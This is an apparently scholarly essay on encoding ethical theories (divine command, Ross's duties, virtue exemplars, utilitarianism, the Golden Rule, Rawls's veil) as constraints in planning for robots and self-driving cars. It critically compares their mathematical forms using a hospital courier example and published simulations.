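1. A learner admires another agent's action if it is pleased by the action and believes that the action had positive utility. An action's utility is the total value, up to some time limit, of the conditions it brings about, minus the value of those it ends.
2. If the learner admires an agent often enough, that agent becomes an exemplar.
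3. The learner watches the exemplar in several situations, works out what those situations have in common, and adopts the resulting trait as its own.

For the last step, they suggest anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that fits all the examples. If an exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the pattern is honesty when talking with anyone.

In one simulation, a seller has one new item and one old item and describes both accurately. The learner, which already treats the seller as an exemplar, learns a form of honesty. When asked about a different item, it answers accurately after 3.6 seconds of computation. The trajectory constraint could not have produced this answer because no exemplar had described that item.

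The trait is narrower than ordinary honesty. As printed, it has the learner state something when it believes that the statement is true and that making it has positive utility. It gives no guidance when the truth would do more harm than good, which could prevent tactless remarks but leaves out the cases that test whether someone is honest. The trait also depends on a utility function, whose source Govindarajulu and colleagues leave to future work. Zagzebski thinks we have no standard of goodness before we identify exemplars, whereas this learner needs a standard for good outcomes before it can admire anyone.

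Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a virtue as a trait that at least $n$ virtuous agents have, but their formula omits the requirement that the agents be virtuous. Any sufficiently common trait therefore qualifies, including a common vice. Even with that requirement added, the definition would depend on counting admirers, because a virtuous agent is one whom at least $n$ others regard as an exemplar.

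Traits could still improve the planner. Suppose porters at two wards avoid the corridor when the patients are asleep. A developer could replace the exact match in $\alpha$ with the trait "avoid corridors where patients are asleep", which would also apply to a third ward that nobody recorded. The constraint would remain linear because the developer can calculate $\alpha$ for every state before planning.

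But anti-unification can't determine which shared features matter. If both recordings happened to come from a Tuesday, the most specific pattern would apply only on Tuesdays. Adding a Wednesday recording would remove that condition, but someone has to notice that such a recording is missing, which again requires recognizing what is morally relevant.

Statistical learning is an alternative to logic for building moral agents. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) recommends imitation learning from moral exemplars. In one such method, inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes behavior and infers a reward function that would make that behavior optimal. It can then use this reward function in new situations.

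In the courier example, Ana's choice of the yard is optimal for any penalty per corridor visit between about 2.47 and 68. In a second hospital, where the yard costs 6 instead of 3, a penalty of 5 would send the robot through the ward and a penalty of 20 through the yard. Ana's recording doesn't show which penalty is right. The method also puts the ethics back into the reward, which ethically compliant planning was meant to avoid.

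### Artificial virtuous agents

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2022) doubts that exemplars are enough. He points out that people disagree about who counts as an exemplar, and that a machine that copies people can only be as virtuous as they are. It may also miss widely accepted principles, such as not discriminating, if its exemplars don't follow them. The virtues a machine needs also depend on its role, so a self-driving truck and a childcare robot need different ones. In the hospital, even an excellent porter may therefore be a poor model for some of what a robot does.

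Stenseke builds agents that learn from experience instead. Their virtues are neural networks that turn information about a situation into a tendency to act. The designer chooses a measure of *eudaimonia* (flourishing) to use as a reward. After each action, a learning system adjusts the virtues based on whether the action brought the agent closer to that goal. Stenseke tested the agents in BridgeWorld, a simulated environment where they have to balance self-interest against cooperation, and they learned to deal with its cooperation problems.

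This design handles Johnson's liar better than imitating recorded exemplars does, because an agent that starts with bad dispositions can improve them without observing a virtuous agent in the same position. The agent can also act in states that no exemplar entered.

The weakness of Stenseke's design as virtue ethics is its reward. Virtue ethicists who base their theory on flourishing think that acting virtuously is part of flourishing, not a means to it. In Stenseke's design, the measure of flourishing comes first, and the virtues are whatever dispositions increase it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes that order of explanation to consequentialists, who define virtues as traits with good consequences. If the designer rewarded only the number of parcels delivered, the courier would develop dispositions that made it fast, and the design would count them as virtues.

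Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, replies to critics who doubt that the framework resembles human virtue. He describes the framework as an adaptable blueprint for machines that can take on morally significant roles, not a recipe for artificial humans. This answers the complaint that the agents lack human feelings, but the designer still has to choose the right reward. In the same thesis, Stenseke recommends starting with the human practice where the machine will work and warns against starting with a moral theory and turning it into a program.

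The trajectory constraint also avoids a risk of trial-and-error learning, where an agent sometimes has to take an action to find out that it lowers the reward. A hospital couldn't let a courier learn to be quiet by waking patients. The developers could train the courier in a simulation first, but they would then have to test how the trained networks behave. The planner, by contrast, can take an action in a modelled state only if some exemplar took the same action in that state.

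## Utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and the veil of ignorance as constraints

Forbidden states, duty penalties and recordings of exemplars concern what the robot does and where it goes, so a planner can apply them without knowing how well off anyone else is. A utilitarian planner needs that information, because the right act depends on how well off everybody would be afterwards. Nashed and colleagues therefore include models of other agents in the ethical context and use them to write constraints for act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and the veil of ignorance.

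### Who counts

The moral community is the set of agents whose interests an ethical decision must take into account. Many forms of utilitarianism include all humans and many animals because they are conscious, while other theories include only beings capable of logical reasoning.

Nashed and colleagues point out that every system that makes ethical decisions has a moral community, even if its developers never wrote one down. For example, a duty to tell the truth covers only those who can communicate. A car's duty to stay in its lane protects its passengers and other motorists, but may neglect cyclists and road workers. Developers are less likely to leave people out if they have to list and model everyone in the community.

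Each model in the ethical context gives the states $s_i$ that agent $i$ can be in and a value function $V_i(s_i)$ for how well things will go for that agent from each state. A planner with no such models is *exclusive*, one that models only part of the community is *selective*, and one that models every member is *inclusive*. The planners for forbidden states, duties and exemplars are all exclusive. The developer decides who is listed as a member of the community, so a planner that models only motorists counts as inclusive if the list leaves out pedestrians, even when they use the same road.

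Planners also differ in what their models contain. A state-aware planner represents the situations other agents can be in, a value-aware planner also represents how good those situations are for them, and a transition-aware planner represents how its own actions might change those situations. Planning for everyone jointly would be most accurate, but it usually takes too much computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes planners that reason about what other agents believe, including what those agents believe about the planner. With four models at each of four levels of such beliefs, the planner has to solve 256 planning problems, each intractable in general. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lists three reasons why consequentialist theories require so much computation: the presence of other agents, the number of possible actions, and uncertainty about the effects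 of those actions.

Nashed and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by stopping at transition awareness. In their models, other agents react to the robot's moves but don't revise their own plans.

### Total value and individual loss

The utilitarian principle, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) states it, is that an act is ethical only if it maximises net expected utility for everyone it affects. To apply this in an MDP, the planner needs two more functions for each agent:

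- The correspondence function $p_i(s,s_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ is in state $s_i$ when the robot is in state $s$.
- The impact function $f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')$ gives the probability that the robot's move from $s$ to $s'$ takes agent $i$ from $s_i$ to $s_i'$.

The expected value for agent $i$ before the robot acts is

$$\hat V_i(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\,V_i(s_i)$$

and the expected value after the robot takes action $a$ is

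$$\check V_i^{a}(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{s_i'}f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\,V_i(s_i')$$

The second formula combines, from left to right, where the agent probably is, where the action probably takes the robot, what that move does to the agent, and how good the result is for the agent.

The act utilitarian principle requires the robot's action in every state to have a total expected value within a tolerance $\tau$ of the highest available total:

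$$\rho_U(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s}\Big(\max_{a}\sum_i\check V_i^{a}(s)-\sum_i\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\Big)$$

The Golden Rule principle requires that no single agent expects to lose more than the tolerance:

$$\rho_G(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s}\bigwedge_{i}\Big(\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\Big)$$

A developer can check every action against either principle before planning starts. Each action that fails gets the constraint $\mu(s,a)=0$, which bans it in state $s$ and keeps the program linear.

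In the courier example, suppose the moral community consists of the patients, treated as one agent, and a nurse waiting at G for the parcel. The patients have a value of 0 while resting and −4 once the robot has entered the ward corridor. The nurse has a value of −2 while the parcel is at S, −1 when it is one move away and 0 when it arrives. Because of the slips, the yard gives the patients an expected value of 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

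| Action at S | Patients | Nurse | Total | Shortfall from best total | Largest individual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ward | −4 | −1 | −5 | 3.6 | 4 |
| yard | −0.4 | −1 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| wait | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the utilitarian principle, the robot takes the yard if the tolerance is below 3.6 and the ward corridor otherwise. Under the Golden Rule, it waits at S forever if the tolerance is below 0.4, takes the yard from 0.4 up to 4, and takes the ward corridor at 4 or above.

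### Utilitarianism with the task in charge

The utilitarian constraint ranks actions by their expected results, so a robot doesn't violate it through bad luck alone. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* defends a similar reading, in which agents must choose what they can rationally believe will maximise utility. At zero tolerance, the constraint permits only the actions with the highest total, and the task reward only breaks ties. Any larger tolerance lets the robot choose an action that is worse for the community because it is better for the task. At a tolerance of 3.6, the courier leaves the patients and the nurse 3.6 worse off in total to save 2 on its own route.

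The community may also be too small. In their experiments, Nashed and colleagues define it as all *other* vehicles nearby on the road. Taken literally, this leaves out the passengers in the car making the decision, whose time a utilitarian would count equally with everyone else's. A developer could fix this by adding the passengers as another member.

Fixed value functions cause a more serious problem. The nurse's value of −2 at S is based on the assumption that the robot is about to set off. Suppose the hospital changes the task reward so that waiting at S has no penalty, because the robot can charge its battery there. With a tolerance of 0.6, the constraint permits waiting, and waiting forever now has the best task value. The parcel never leaves, but the community's loss is calculated at every step as only 0.6, as if the parcel would leave on the next step.

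Avoiding this would require the nurse's value function to depend on the robot's policy. But then the planner could not determine which actions to ban until it had chosen a policy, so the bans would no longer form a simple list.

### A cap on loss

The familiar version of the Golden Rule, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, is "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." Under this version, agents consult their own wishes, but $\rho_G$ uses only the other agents' values.

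*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* recalls Kant's objection to the Golden Rule that a judge who doesn't want to go to prison couldn't send a criminal there. This is a reason to leave out the agent's own preferences. Checking an action against the preferences of everyone affected allows for people wanting different things, but according to the paper it misses the recursive part of the rule, which is that people should also consider how they would want others to take their preferences into account.

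The constraint would still forbid the judge from sending the criminal to prison, because the criminal's loss would far exceed any small tolerance. Someone applying the Golden Rule recursively could ask whether they would accept a fair system of punishment if they had committed the crime, but the formula includes only the size of the criminal's loss.

A cap on loss is closer to the negative form of the Golden Rule. The New World Encyclopedia's *Golden Rule* contrasts the positive form in the Sermon on the Mount with Hillel's "What is hateful to you, do not to your fellow neighbor." The positive form gives the courier robot a reason to bring the nurse the parcel. Under the constraint, a robot that leaves the nurse waiting causes no loss, since the nurse is no worse off than before. Changing the nurse's values to reflect an endless wait wouldn't change this, because they would be equally low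 before and after each step.

Nashed and colleagues say that Golden Rule policies have bounded effects on other agents, but the bound applies to each decision, not to a whole run. If the robot crossed the yard ten times, and the patients had time to settle in between, a tolerance of 0.4 would permit all ten crossings, with an expected total loss of 4. The same tolerance would forbid a single trip through the ward corridor, which requires a tolerance of at least 4.

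### Equality behind a veil

Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, imagines people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing their class, wealth, talents or idea of a good life. This veil of ignorance stops anyone from tailoring the principles to their own position. Rawls argues that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow social and economic inequalities only if the inequalities benefit everyone, in particular the least advantaged.

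In the encoding, the veil $\mathcal V$ is a list of features of a state that the planner ignores when it compares agents. A state $s$ of the robot and a state $s_i$ of another agent are equivalent, written $s\sim s_i$, if all their other features match. The principle requires the robot's value in $s$ to be within the tolerance of the other agent's value in every equivalent state:

$$\rho_{\mathcal V}(\pi)=\bigwedge_{i}\bigwedge_{s}\bigwedge_{s_i}\Big(s\sim s_i\Rightarrow\big|V^\pi(s)-V_i(s_i)\big|\le\tau\Big)$$

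Suppose a porter called Dev makes the same deliveries as the courier robot but has no pass for the ward corridor. Dev's best route from S is the yard, with a value of −3.9, while the robot can get −1.9 by taking the ward corridor. If the veil hides who has a pass and the tolerance is 0.5, the robot's value at S can be no higher than −3.4. It may therefore take the ward corridor in at most a quarter of its runs.

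This doesn't help Dev, whose value is a fixed number in the model. The robot can close the gap only by changing its own value, which here means making itself slower. The people in Rawls's thought experiment would see no point in this because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they feel no envy and don't give up advantages to prevent others from having more.

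Suppose the robot could also take the ward corridor and carry some of Dev's parcels:

| Arrangement | Robot | Dev | Gap | Worst off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both use the yard | −3.9 | −3.9 | 0 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| robot uses the ward | −1.9 | −3.9 | 2 | −3.9 | −2.9 |
| robot uses the ward and helps Dev | −2.6 | −3.4 | 0.8 | −3.4 | −3.0 |

A tolerance of 0.5 permits only the arrangement in which both use the yard, but neither Rawls nor the economist John Harsanyi argues for near-equality for its own sake. The rule closest to Rawls's view of inequality is to make the worst-off courier as well off as possible, which favors helping Dev. Behind Harsanyi's thinner veil, people know everyone's circumstances but not which person they are. He concludes that they would maximize average utility, which here means the robot uses the ward without helping. Philosophers still argue about what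 people would choose behind Rawls's own veil, and *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* defends Rawls's answer against Johan Gustafsson.

Concern for the worst off is not too hard to program. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents*, by Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, presents learning agents that use maximin, the rule of improving the worst position. In simulated harvesting, the norms that emerged among these agents gave the worst off a better outcome than the norms in the comparison societies did.

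Applying the veil to one robot's route also goes beyond what Rawls's principles cover, which is the basic structure of society, such as its constitution and economic system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists separate principles for individuals, including duties to help others and not to injure the innocent. A hospital policy on who gets a ward pass would be a closer fit because it is a rule that people share, though it is still far from a constitution.

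The constraint has a mathematical fault. Nashed and colleagues add it to the primal program, where the robot's value at S can't be below −1.9, the value of the best action. A tolerance of 0.5 requires the robot's value at S to be −3.4 or lower, so the program has no solution, even though always taking the yard would match Dev's value exactly. With a tolerance of 2 or more, the robot always takes the ward corridor, as it would without any constraint.

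The opposite error occurs if Dev is better off. If Dev had a value of −1 at S, the program would raise the robot's value to −1.5, which no policy can achieve. It would then return the ward route as a solution, even though the real gap is 0.9.

For a robot that always starts at S, a developer could instead limit the total reward with a linear constraint in the occupancy program. Constraints that limit the values of many states at once are generally nonlinear.

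### Merging lanes

To see how the constraints work, Nashed and colleagues simulated two lanes of self-driving cars merging into one. A car's state records its lane, its position in the lane, whether it is moving, and how many cars have yet to merge from each lane. The car loses 1 for every step until it reaches the single lane. When it has the right of way, it can *continue*, which prevents the car in the other lane from merging, or *allow* that car to merge. Without a moral constraint, it always continues.

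With two positions in each lane, each framework produced these policies as the tolerance rose:

| Framework | No policy | Always allow | Depends on the state | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | 0 to 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, extra accident risk | 0 to 0.50 | – | – | from 0.50 |
| Veil over lane | 0 to 1.69 | – | – | from 1.69 |
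| Veil over movement | 0 to 1.50 | – | – | from 1.50 |
| Veil over both | 0 to 1.78 | – | – | from 1.78 |

The tolerances in different rows measure different things. The Golden Rule limits one car's loss, while the utilitarian principle limits a shortfall in the total for all the cars, so the smaller numbers for the Golden Rule don't make it more permissive.

Act utilitarianism is always realizable because some action always has the highest total utility, even if every option is terrible. The Golden Rule is unrealizable if, in some state, every available action is too bad for somebody. This happened when Nashed and colleagues added a chance of causing an accident, and they regard the failure as a useful warning.

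The results for the veil are what the fault in the primal program would produce. The cars share one model, so if two equivalent states differ in value by more than the tolerance, the better one is too high and the program can't lower it. If no gap is that large, the constraint changes nothing and the car always continues. The threshold of 1.69 would then be the largest gap between the lanes when nobody gives way, which reveals little about how a driver behind a veil would choose. (Nashed and colleagues report only deterministic policies here, and note that these solutions can also yield random ones.)

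Generating the constraints usually took longer than solving for the policy. If every agent has the same number of states, the upper bound on the work for act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule grows with the fourth power of that number, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 16. For the veil of ignorance, which doesn't consider the effects of actions, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by four. With about 100 states and four agents, the Golden Rule's bound is about 2.4 billion operations, but Nashed and colleagues generated policies in under a second because most transitions in their model are impossible and the program can skip them. They timed problems with up to 14 cars and more than 1,700 states per car.

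Further tests used models of other cars that contain no information. With uniform impact functions, the car always continued at every tolerance under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule. Under act utilitarianism, this is because every move has the same effect on the other cars, so all actions get the same total and the task reward determines the choice. With uniform correspondence functions, the car had no information about where the others were. The utilitarian car then did not allow in every state at any tolerance, and it always continued only once the tolerance reached 23.43. The Golden Rule had no solution below a tolerance of 60.

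A planner can therefore lose all useful information about its effects on others and still label its policy moral at zero tolerance. The test compares the original models only with complete ignorance, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is enough.

### Policies that no tolerance produces

The Golden Rule never made the car always allow, and act utilitarianism never makes the robot in the courier example wait forever. Changing the tolerance can't produce either policy.

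For both principles, raising the tolerance can only remove bans. At each tolerance, the planner returns the best policy for the task among those still allowed. As the tolerance rises from zero, the planner therefore returns a sequence of policies, each at least as good for the task as the one before, ending with the unconstrained policy. No tolerance produces a policy outside this sequence. The utilitarian courier can take the yard even at zero tolerance, and the yard is better for the task than waiting forever, so the planner never returns waiting forever. The Golden Rule bans the yard at low tolerances, so the planner returns waiting there. Neither principle ever requires the courier to toss a coin between ward and yard, because bans alone never require a random choice.

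In the lane simulation, always continuing was the only policy that both principles produced. The price of morality did not reflect every change, because it can stay the same when a higher tolerance improves the policy outside the worst-affected state. A developer who adjusts the tolerance while watching only the price of morality could miss a change in who has to wait.

### The case for simplified frameworks

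Nashed and colleagues, like Svegliato and colleagues, call their frameworks simplified. They don't claim that any of the three is best, and they think every major ethical theory faces serious counterexamples. Their simulations are meant to show which behavior each framework permits.

They also say that approximation may be acceptable, even in a system meant to prevent corner-cutting, if developers clearly communicate the assumptions and shortcomings. They worry more about what developers leave out of the model than about approximate algorithms, whose errors mathematicians understand. For example, a meal-planning system could find the perfect diet by its own measure and still ignore allergies, religious rules and the cost of food.

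Listing the moral community helps expose such omissions, but someone has to know whom to list and what those people value. Nashed and colleagues think this requires meeting the people affected, and that crowdsourced surveys are too general. Testing is also difficult. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett wrote in 2023 that flaws in a model are nearly impossible to find until a system operates in the real world, and that they knew of no ethical planners operating there.

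Their defence is persuasive when the model omits a pedestrian or only roughly estimates how long a nurse will wait, because developers can disclose these simplifications and later improve the model. It is less persuasive for the veil of ignorance. Even with a more detailed model of Dev, the robot would still try to match Dev's value, whereas Rawls would ask whether the arrangement makes Dev better off.

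## Whether the encoded theories still differ from one another

A divine command theorist, a follower of Ross and a virtue ethicist disagree about what makes an action right. Once a developer has encoded their theories, each is a condition on the same occupancies, and the theories may differ only in their data. The best available evidence on this is a simulation in which Svegliato and colleagues made one self-driving car follow each of the three theories in turn.

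### The driving simulation

The car has to get from a start location to a goal in a small city. The speed limit is 25 mph on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. At each location, the car turns onto a road and detects whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2). It then chooses a low speed (10 mph under the limit), a normal speed (at the limit) or a high speed (10 mph over), and cruises to the next location.

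The reward measures only time. A turn takes 5 seconds, each 10 mph of acceleration takes 2 seconds, and cruising takes the length of the road divided by the speed.

Divine command theory forbids either "hazardous" states, which involve driving at high speed, or both these and "inconsiderate" states, which involve driving at normal speed in heavy traffic. The duties are again smooth and careful operation, and neglecting careful operation carries the higher penalty. For virtue ethics, the "cautious" exemplars match their speed to the traffic, as before. One setting adds "proactive" exemplars, who avoid highways and two places full of students, the School and the College.

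The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the unconstrained car's value.

| Theory and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbid hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbid hazardous and inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
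| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Svegliato and colleagues also plot four policies for a trip from Home to the Office. The unconstrained car takes Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway, always at high speed. With both kinds of state forbidden, it takes the same roads at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. With duties and a tolerance of 9, it drives the same way except that it sometimes goes faster on Gray Street. With cautious and proactive exemplars, it takes Gray Street, Merrick Road, Pleasant Street, State Street and Oak Road, which avoids the highway but adds two roads to the trip.

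### Two theories with the same prices

Forbidding hazardous and inconsiderate states costs exactly as much as following cautious exemplars, on all three trips. The speeds that each context allows explain why:

| Context | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of state forbidden | low or normal | low |
| Cautious exemplars | normal | low |
| Duties at zero tolerance | normal | low |

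The only difference is that the forbidden states allow the car to drive at low speed in light traffic, which almost never saves time. Ignoring discounting, reaching normal speed takes 2 seconds longer than reaching low speed, but the car makes up that time unless the road is shorter than about 0.02 miles for a city street, 0.09 miles for a county road or 0.27 miles for a highway.

So the two contexts permit different policies, but under this reward they have the same best policy. If the reward penalized fuel use instead, and the car used less fuel at low speed, the car with forbidden states would drive at low speed in light traffic, while the car with cautious exemplars would still drive at the speed limit.

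The duties would also give the same prices of morality at zero tolerance, which Svegliato and colleagues didn't test. This agreement doesn't come only from the choice of reward.

### A duty budget with nothing to spend

Let $\Phi(s')$ be the total penalty for all the duties neglected in state $s'$. Suppose it is positive in every forbidden state and zero everywhere else. With a tolerance of zero, the duty constraint is

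$$\sum_s\sum_a\sum_{s'}\mu(s,a)\,T(s,a,s')\,\Phi(s')\le 0$$

Occupancies, probabilities and penalties are never negative, so no term can cancel another, and the sum can only meet the limit if every term is zero. Terms for states that aren't forbidden are zero already. For a forbidden state $f$, we can divide by the positive number $\Phi(f)$, which leaves

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every } s,a,f$$

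This is the constraint for divine command theory. The converse also holds, so the two constraints permit the same occupancies. The size of the penalties makes no difference, so a duty with a penalty of 1 binds as strictly as one with a penalty of 1,000.

The moral principles behind the constraints agree only about states the policy visits. For example, a courier that waits at S forever satisfies the duty principle, but it violates the divine command principle if the model includes the loading bay.

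Engineers use the same mathematics without any moral theory in mind. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to keep a learning agent safe. One limits the expected total of a cost, another limits expected visits to a set of unsafe states, and a third limits the probability of ever reaching one. The rest apply a limit at each step or require it to hold with certainty. The seven rules differ when their thresholds are positive. If the cost falls only on unsafe states and every threshold is zero, all seven are equivalent to "never enter an unsafe state", by the argument above.

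A positive tolerance separates the duties from the other theories again. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. About 17% of runs then do no damage, and about 13% do more than ten units. If the limit must hold in every run, the optimal policy is to go left exactly five times.

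A developer could turn the second limit into a list of permitted actions by adding a damage count to the state and permitting left only while the count is below 5. The limit on the average can't become such a list. With a tolerance of 0.5, the courier may take the ward corridor in at most 4/9 of its runs, but a list that permits both ward and yard at S would let it take the ward corridor in any share of its runs.

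### Turning commands into exemplars

For any set of forbidden states, a developer can list every state-action pair that has no chance of leading into the set and, for each pair, invent a one-step recording of an exemplar taking that action in that state. The alignment function is then true for exactly those pairs, so the divine command principle and the virtue principle allow the same policies and agree in every state, including those a policy never visits.

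For the courier with W forbidden, the four entries in the list are wait at S, go at W, go at Y and stay at G. The exemplar at S is a porter who never sets off. Few people would call that porter virtuous, but the planner cannot reject the exemplar for that reason.

The reverse translation, from a virtue constraint to a set of forbidden states, isn't always possible. Suppose the robot can leave the ward corridor gently or at speed, and both actions always lead to G. If every recorded porter went gently, the virtue constraint bans leaving at speed. No set of forbidden states can ban leaving at speed without also banning the gentle exit.

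A list of approved actions may have no equivalent set of forbidden states even when the actions' outcomes differ. A developer who wants to keep everything the exemplars did can forbid only states that no approved action might lead to. An equivalent set therefore exists only if each unapproved action has some chance of ending in such a state. The list from Ana and Ben's recordings includes the yard but not the ward, and a slip in the yard leads to W, so forbidding W would ban both routes. The rule "Take the yard, not the ward" is easy to follow, and the courier loses only 2 by obeying it, but forbidden states can't express it in this model.

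With a larger state space, a developer can rule out a choice by forbidding states. If each state also records the previous state and action, the courier's four states become eight, and the developer can forbid "in W after choosing ward" while allowing "in W after choosing yard". The driving model already does this in part, because a road state includes the speed the car has just chosen. Forbidding that state amounts to forbidding the choice, which is one reason why commands and exemplars gave such similar results in the simulation. Whether the two encodings are equivalent therefore depends on how much detail an engineer puts in the state, rather than on what the theories say about God or character.

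The same translation covers two of the theories that need a moral community. Nashed and colleagues encode act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule as bans on actions, so each constraint is also a list of permitted actions. At zero tolerance, the utilitarian list for the courier permits yard at S and the only available action in every other state. Ana's and Ben's recordings gave the same list. The solver's problem would therefore be the same whether the constraint came from a utilitarian calculation about patients and a nurse or from films of two considerate porters.

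Of the six encodings, only the veil of ignorance and a duty budget with a positive tolerance cannot be reduced to rules that allow or forbid individual actions, because both limit quantities.

### More exemplars, higher prices

The last two rows of the price table conflict with Svegliato and colleagues' definition of virtue ethics. They write the final setting as the union of the cautious and proactive trajectories, and report that the price rises "with more moral trajectories". Under their definition, extra trajectories only add permitted actions, so the price can't rise.

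Adding exemplars leaves the planner every option it had, so the best value in each state cannot get worse and the price of morality cannot rise. Yet the reported prices rise from 21.13% to 40.89%, from 22.35% to 94.43%, and from 27.92% to 30.28%. The plotted route also leaves Sunrise Highway. Cautious exemplars drive on every road, including that one, so adding exemplars who avoid highways does not explain the change.

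The experiments used the Morality.js library, but the short example on its npm page doesn't show how the software combined the two sets of trajectories. The most likely explanation is that the final setting used only exemplars who were both cautious and proactive. That set of trajectories would be smaller than the cautious set alone, so prices should be higher under the definition, and the car would drive at the speeds and on the roads shown in the plot. The definition could then be correct as printed, and only the union sign and the phrase about "more" trajectories would be wrong.

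Alternatively, the software may have allowed any action in states without a recording. Then, if the cautious trajectories covered only speeds and the proactive ones only turns, adding the turns would restrict the car further. But the alignment function would have to differ from the printed one, which permits no action in an unrecorded state.

If the first explanation is right, the row with the largest losses isn't specific to virtue ethics either. If a developer added the highways, and the roads that lead to the School and the College, to the forbidden states, the car would make the same trips with the same losses under divine command theory. The jump from 22.35% to 94.43% on the second task would measure the loss from avoiding those roads, whatever authority or reason the developer cited.

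### What happens when the hospital changes

These equivalences hold for one fixed model. If the model changes, contexts that had the same effect can come apart.

Suppose the hospital opens a tunnel from S. Entering it gives a reward of −2, the robot can't slip there, and one more move takes it to G, for a total value of −2.9. The next table shows the courier's best policy before and after the tunnel opens, with the same forbidden states, penalties and recordings. The utilitarian planner also needs new entries for how the tunnel affects other people. In this example, the tunnel doesn't disturb the patients and brings the parcel as close to the nurse as the yard does.

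| Context | Before the tunnel | After the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| W forbidden | wait forever, −10 | tunnel, −2.9 |
| Duty not to disturb, tolerance 0.5 | ward 4/9, yard 5/9, −3.01 | ward 1/2, tunnel 1/2, −2.4 |
| Ana's and Ben's recordings | yard, −3.9 | yard, −3.9 |
| Act utilitarianism, tolerance 0 | yard, −3.9 | tunnel, −2.9 |

Before the tunnel opened, the exemplars and the utilitarian calculation produced the same list. Now the utilitarian planner bans the yard, because patients could slip there and the tunnel avoids that risk. The planner that follows recordings prohibits anything they don't show, whereas planners given forbidden states or duties permit anything the developer didn't mention. It therefore bans the tunnel, since no recording shows a porter using it. The virtue principle as printed covers every state, so under it this planner has no moral policy until such a recording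 exists.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) also think engineers should recognise virtue in a machine by how it behaves under change. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, they describe virtues as fairly stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change, and propose testing agents by reversing their incentives or replacing the agents they work with. A courier bound by Ana's and Ben's recordings would do well when incentives change, since no reward could make it enter the ward. But the same is true of a courier bound by any list of permitted actions, including one that came from a command. New contexts are harder, and the courier would fail as soon as the tunnel opens. Ghasemi and Crowley criticise rule-based methods for this kind of brittleness, and the trajectory constraint works like a rule-based method despite its name.

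One alternative they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, doesn't reduce to a list. The developer writes a model policy that shows the virtuous tendency, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the mean squared difference between its own action probabilities and the model's. Suppose the courier's model policy always chooses the yard, and the difference is measured only at S. The robot then takes the ward half the time if the weight on the difference is 3, and one time in ten if it is 15. No finite weight stops it from ever taking the ward. The result is a tendency rather than a prohibition, which is closer to how people talk about character. But this method also puts the ethics back into the reward, so a larger reward for taking the ward would weaken the tendency. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing all moral guidance to a single number.

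### Rival theories or different questionnaires

One way to read these results is that the encoded theories are no longer rivals. They reduce to a small set of mathematical forms, mostly lists of permitted actions, which can be filled in several ways. A solver given the courier's list produces the same robot behavior whether the list came from scripture, a camera or a welfare calculation. On this reading, calling a planner "virtuous" or "utilitarian" describes only where its constraints came from.

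On the other reading, all of this is true, but developers need a moral theory for the form it gives them to fill in, because different forms make them look for different facts. Svegliato and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an ethicist must choose a form for the ethical context that reflects the theory's fundamental principles. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), for example, tests a planner on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A developer listing forbidden states has to decide whether theft is on the list, and can then stop. A developer filling in duties has to compare theft with leaving a person in danger, and Ross's duty of reparation adds the question of whether to replace the insulin later. A utilitarian context requires a model of the owner, so its developer will probably find out whether the owner is diabetic too. All three contexts might permit the same action,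 but the first developer could reach that result without asking about the owner.

The forms also differ in how much computation they require. The published upper bounds for checking the courier's policy are 40 operations with one forbidden state, 241 with one duty, 260 with two recordings of two steps each, and about 15,000 for act utilitarianism with the patients and the nurse in the model.

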